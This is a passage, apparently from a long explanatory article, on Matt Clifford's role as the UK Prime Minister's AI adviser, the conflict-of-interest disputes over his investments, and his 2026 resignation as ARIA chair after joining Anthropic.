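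Kyle's diary provides some support for her view. In the first three months of 2025 he had more than 20 meetings with AI, chip and computing companies. His first listed meeting that year with the creative industries about AI and copyright was on 10 March, two weeks after the consultation closed. In April he met newspaper publishers and, later that month, Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA. Some of this imbalance is to be expected of a technology secretary, and other ministers also dealt with copyright.

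Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge University, told Democracy for Sale that many people in civil society were frustrated at how little access they had to technology policymaking, and that government should talk to a wider circle of experts. Mariano delli Santi of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, had made a similar argument to openDemocracy in 2024. He accepted that businesses should take part but thought listening mainly to them would give ministers an unbalanced picture.

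Spotlight on Corruption, which campaigns against corruption in Britain, focused on disclosure and criticised DSIT more than Clifford. Its director, Sue Hawley, said the Hakluyt story suggested that the government was not managing Clifford's conflicts of interest effectively. Her colleague George Havenhand said that withholding hundreds of declared interests raised serious questions about whether DSIT was managing them robustly. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, took a similar view and called the incomplete register a "failure of government".

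Other people thought Clifford had too much power for someone unelected and worried too much about AI safety. The Financial Times had reported those complaints in 2024, before he took the post. He was thus accused of being both too anxious about AI and too friendly to the companies building it, which suggests that part of the dispute was about policy and that anyone in the job would have faced it.

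Clifford also had many admirers. The peer who opened the Lords exchange in June declared technology interests, then called his report "excellent". TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) said the government had relied on his expertise and his deep ties to Silicon Valley and AI start-ups. Even Democracy for Sale described him as widely respected in the field.

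The case for using him is practical. Few officials know first-hand how AI start-ups raise money or why founders move to California, and the people who do mostly work or invest in the industry. The civil service struggles to hire them at its usual pay, as Clifford argued in the Action Plan. Using an unpaid adviser avoids the pay problem but brings a conflict of interest. An industry source quoted by Democracy for Sale accepted that government needs entrepreneurs, but objected to one man with so many AI investments writing the policy.

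### Did his interests shape policy?

There is strong evidence that DSIT disclosed too little, too late, but only weak evidence that Clifford's investments changed any policy. Neither Democracy for Sale nor openDemocracy reported a case in which he intervened for a company he had a stake in.

He clearly influenced policy through the Action Plan. For instance, the UK government's *Financial Services AI Champions Terms of Reference* credits his recommendation for the decision to appoint AI champions in key industries. But he made that recommendation before he became adviser. Decisions that he changed after January 2025 are much harder to find, and his influence probably peaked before the post began.

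Copyright is the best test, because critics tied it directly to his investments. EF's companies stood to benefit from looser rules on training data, as did every other AI developer in Britain. The Startup Coalition, an industry group part-funded by Google, lobbied for the change. EF's chief operating officer sat on the coalition's board, EF had stakes in at least eight companies involved in the coalition, and ministers met the group about once a month to discuss AI regulation and copyright. The coalition replied that speaking up for start-ups was its job, and EF's support for it was public. Even so, ministers could hear the same case from their adviser and from a lobby group linked to his firm, and mistakenly think the two were independent.

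The government opened its copyright consultation before it published the Action Plan. Ministers may already have favoured changing the copyright rules, or Clifford may have persuaded them in the autumn. The rules had not changed a year later, so if he was pushing for his firm's interests, he had made little progress.

Influence over individual companies is harder to rule out. On 10 March 2025 Kyle held an introductory meeting with Helsing, a company in which Clifford owned shares. Nothing connects Clifford to that meeting, and his conditions required him to keep out of any discussion where he had a financial interest. But DSIT does not appear to have published a record of his recusals, so nobody outside government can check whether he complied.

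## His departure in 2025 and the dispute over his move to Anthropic in 2026

In June 2025, Clifford announced on LinkedIn that he would stop advising the Prime Minister at the end of July, a little over halfway through his one-year term. He said he needed to spend more time with a sick family member, as Nugent (2025) reported in *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister’s advisor on AI*.

Clifford called the unpaid work a year-long "tour of duty" (Hersey, 2025, *UK prime minister’s national AI blueprint advisor Matt Clifford steps down*), so he was counting the months he spent writing the Action Plan. He expected the work to continue without him and pointed to the £2 billion the government had set aside for AI in its spending review (Research Live, *Government’s AI adviser to depart for personal reasons*). He also wrote that there was "so much more to do" to make AI go well. A government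 spokesperson said ministers would build on his work by strengthening AI expertise across government (Health Tech World, *UK AI adviser to step down after six months*).

He stayed on as chair of EF and ARIA. On 3 September 2025, he gave evidence about ARIA to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The committee's chair, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, challenged his position at ARIA a year later.

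### The next adviser

Downing Street named Jade Leung as the new adviser on 15 August 2025. She was chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute and would split her time between the institute and Number 10, reporting to both Starmer and Kyle. Clifford's four duties had all concerned growth, talent and British capability. According to 10 Downing Street's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), the government also asked Leung to help Britain prepare for the effects of "transformative AI". Her job title no longer included the word "Opportunities".

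Leung had led governance work at OpenAI before moving into government in October 2023, when she joined the institute. Clifford called her "a major upgrade on the last AI adviser", according to BusinessCloud.

It is unclear whether Leung, or anyone else, has held the post since Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026. Burnham's government abolished DSIT and gave AI its own minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet. That may have reduced the need for a personal adviser. Responsibility for ARIA passed to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

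### The job at Anthropic

On 2 September 2026, Clifford announced that he was joining Anthropic as managing director of international affairs. He would lead its work with governments outside North America, apparently including Britain's. According to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*, he reports to Tino Cuéllar, the chief global affairs officer, in a team of 70. Clifford said that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, that people everywhere wanted "real agency" over the technology, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

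Anthropic described the team's task as maintaining productive relationships with governments. Onwurah called the job "a global lobbying role". The government's rules for former ministers define lobbying as communicating with government to influence a decision, policy or contract in an employer's interest, and much of Clifford's job probably fits that definition.

He planned to keep chairing ARIA. The agency already held a commercial licence with Anthropic, as it did with other AI providers, according to Sifted's reporting, cited in The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Anthropic said that Clifford had no part in or access to ARIA's commercial discussions with the company. ARIA's executives had handled them with outside lawyers, behind an "ethical wall" that kept the information from him.

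A licence to use AI models is a fairly ordinary purchase and was probably the easiest part of the conflict to manage. ARIA's research funding was harder, because much of it goes to work on AI or work that relies on it. Tom Darling, who runs The New Contract, a campaign for a fair transition to AI, made this case in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026), arguing that ARIA's chair has confidential information about the value and activities of British companies that Anthropic might want to buy. Anthropic had bought at least four start-ups in 2026, including the biotech firm Coefficient Bio for a reported $400 million.

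### What officials agreed before the announcement

The government had known about the job for a month. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), wrote to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had learned on 31 July that Clifford intended to join Anthropic. They had then used the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies to assess whether he could still chair ARIA, and in August had agreed mitigations with BIST's interim Permanent Secretary.

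Under these mitigations, Clifford had to recuse himself from decisions that could be considered to benefit Anthropic. There were also safeguards to stop information he obtained as chair from being used to the company's advantage.

In August, Clifford also completed what he called his "first full term" at ARIA, four years after he started. This gave the government a natural opportunity to replace him, about two weeks after officials heard about his new job at Anthropic. McDonald did not say when ministers had agreed to a further term, or whether anyone reconsidered it. Ministers may have agreed to it months earlier, but the new job was a good reason to reconsider.

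### The resignation

Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September, two days after the announcement. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called Clifford's plan to hold both posts "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether ministers would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal to resolve.

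Clifford decided on Sunday 6 September to resign and announced it the next day. He said he did not want the Anthropic job to become "a distraction from Aria's incredible work", as Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. Jonathan Reynolds, the Secretary of State at BIST, had asked him to stay until 6 November so that the government could look for a successor.

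The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced Clifford out, according to The Next Web. Clifford presented his departure as his own choice and told Darling on X that nobody had asked him to resign. McDonald also wrote that Clifford "decided" to step down, and none of the published letters shows a minister asking him to go. But Clifford had planned to do both jobs, and officials had approved the arrangement. The only known change between Wednesday and Sunday was the public criticism. He most likely made the decision himself, because of that criticism.

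Darling also wrote, mistakenly, that Clifford would stay as interim chair for six months. Clifford's post and McDonald's letter both give the end date as 6 November, two months after he resigned.

Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business and Trade Committee, which scrutinises BIST, wrote to Reynolds on 7 September. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), he complained that the department had not told the committee about the resignation. He asked for answers to six questions by 11 September.

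McDonald's letter to Onwurah a week after that deadline covers some of the same ground:

- **When ministers knew.** Byrne asked when Clifford had told Reynolds. McDonald gave the date officials found out, but not the date Reynolds did.
- **How officials judged the risk.** McDonald named the code they had used but did not explain why they thought recusal would be enough.
- **Publication.** Byrne wanted the assessments, advice and mitigations published. McDonald summarised the August mitigations and did not release the assessment.
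- **Future rules.** Byrne asked for a review of the rules on moving between senior policy roles and technology companies. McDonald promised only a review of how BIST manages conflicts of interest.

McDonald also did not answer Onwurah's question about the limits of recusal. This was the most important question because the answer would show how the government might treat the next case.

### Stricter safeguards for the last two months

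McDonald listed a second set of mitigations for the period up to 6 November. Clifford now had to stay out of discussions and decisions that could affect the wider AI sector in ways that disproportionately benefited Anthropic, even indirectly. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic while he remained chair, and he could not use his position to support the company's interests, fundraising or public profile. He also had to consider whether Anthropic's public positions might appear to conflict with his duties at ARIA, and to raise any concerns early. ARIA had to report to BIST every two weeks on how it was applying the mitigations, and its chief executive had to brief the whole board on them.

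These look much tougher than the August mitigations, although part of the difference may be that McDonald gave the second set in full and only summarised the first. Even so, it is odd that Clifford faced stricter conditions for a two-month handover than for an open-ended period as chair. McDonald said he was confident in the new mitigations but did not say what had been wrong with the old ones. The ban on partnerships also meant that ARIA could not make a new agreement with one of the leading AI companies, however useful, because of who its chair was.

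By 1 December 2026, ARIA's *Our team* page no longer listed Clifford and did not name a chair. It described a board with seven non-executive directors but listed only six people.

### Was recusal enough?

Anthropic had said Clifford's work with governments would not conflict with his work at ARIA, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role*. ARIA said BIST had formally reviewed the arrangement and agreed "robust mitigations". Ministers also defended the process. Clifford had told the government about the job before he took it, officials had assessed it, and nobody has accused him of acting improperly.

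The defenders could also have pointed to Max Jaderberg, a non-executive director on the same board, who is president of Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. As with Clifford's advisory work, people who know the technology often have a stake in it. If recusal is enough for Jaderberg, it is reasonable to ask why it was not enough for Clifford.

One answer is that the chair has more power than other directors and is responsible for ARIA's policy on conflicts of interest, which is awkward when he has the most obvious conflict. Clifford's job at Anthropic made this worse because it involved dealing with governments, so ministers could have met him both as the head of a public agency and as a company's representative.

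Recusal also cannot remove what someone already knows. Clifford could leave the room when the board discussed Anthropic, but a paper about a promising British start-up might be useful to Anthropic without mentioning it. The August safeguards prohibited using such information, but outsiders had little chance of checking compliance because ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act.

Byrne was more concerned with appearances, and asked how far BIST had considered how the arrangement would look to Parliament and the public. McDonald replied to Onwurah that officials had looked at perceived as well as actual conflicts. If so, they badly misjudged the perception, because the arrangement lasted only five days after it became public.

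The critics had the better case on ARIA. Recusal might have worked if the licence had been the only connection. But avoiding every decision that mattered to an AI company would have kept Clifford out of a large part of ARIA's work and left him doing little of his job as chair.

Darling's wider complaint is about Clifford's contacts, which the resignation does not address. He argued that British AI companies would now compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who had the phone number of every senior politician and official who mattered, and who had gained that access as those companies' supposed champion. This is partly fair, but Clifford was well connected before he wrote the Action Plan, and Darling did not identify a contract that any company had lost. Some people in the industry were pleased. Dom Hallas, who runs the Startup Coalition, the lobby group with links to EF, called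 the move "exciting stuff".

### Rules on jobs after government

The government could attach conditions to Clifford's job at Anthropic only because he still chaired ARIA. The 10-week limits that followed his adviser post ran out in early October 2025, almost 11 months before he announced the new job, and the condition on taking other jobs had applied only while he was an adviser.

The Business Appointment Rules, which govern the jobs that ministers and officials take after leaving government, most likely didn't cover him either. Under the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, civil servants and special advisers may need approval for a new job, and senior staff are covered for two years after their last day of paid Civil Service employment. Clifford was unpaid and was neither a civil servant nor a special adviser. The UK government classes direct ministerial appointees as public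 office holders, and DSIT had held him to the code for board members of public bodies. A little doubt remains because the Cabinet Office's *Business Appointment Rules* for ministers also refer broadly to "all other Crown servants". But McDonald's letter did not mention the rules, and the special 10-week limit would have been strange if a two-year one already applied.

Rishi Sunak's case shows what the rules can involve. In September 2025, 14 months after he left office as Prime Minister, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then vetted such jobs, allowed him to become a paid senior adviser to Anthropic, with conditions. ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* (2025) prohibited him from using privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving office, he also could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, advise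 it on government bids or contracts, or initiate any contact with the government on its behalf. His role was limited to general advice on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak said he would give his pay to charity.

Clifford started at Anthropic 13 months after leaving Downing Street, about the same gap as Sunak's. Under Sunak's conditions, he could still have taken the job, but he could not have approached the British government for Anthropic until the end of July 2027, which would have removed one of the most important countries from his brief.

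ACOBA might also have found Clifford's history more of a concern than Sunak's. It was partly reassured that Sunak had never met Anthropic one-to-one as Prime Minister, and the Cabinet Office noted that the government's agreements with the company came after he left office. Clifford was the Prime Minister's adviser when Kyle signed the partnership with Anthropic in February 2025. He was still in post in July, when DSIT launched a research project on AI safeguards that included the company. No published record shows that he worked on either agreement, but an official vetting the Anthropic job would have had to ask whether he did.

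There are good reasons to treat an unpaid adviser more leniently than a former prime minister. Sunak had access to almost everything in government, whereas Clifford worked one day a week on a single subject. Two years of restrictions might also put people off short public jobs that are already hard to fill. But AI policy was the subject most useful to Anthropic, and Clifford probably knew more than Sunak did about the current government's thinking on it.

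The government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025, according to GovDiff's *Closure of the Independent Advisory Committee on Business Appointments* (2025). Former ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards. Darling wants a legally required cooling-off period for anyone who moves from making policy to a company affected by it. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can weaken the state's position when it later argues for caution.

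McDonald's mitigations cover only the period when Clifford was still chair. McDonald's letter does not limit Clifford's contact with ARIA or ministers after 6 November 2026.
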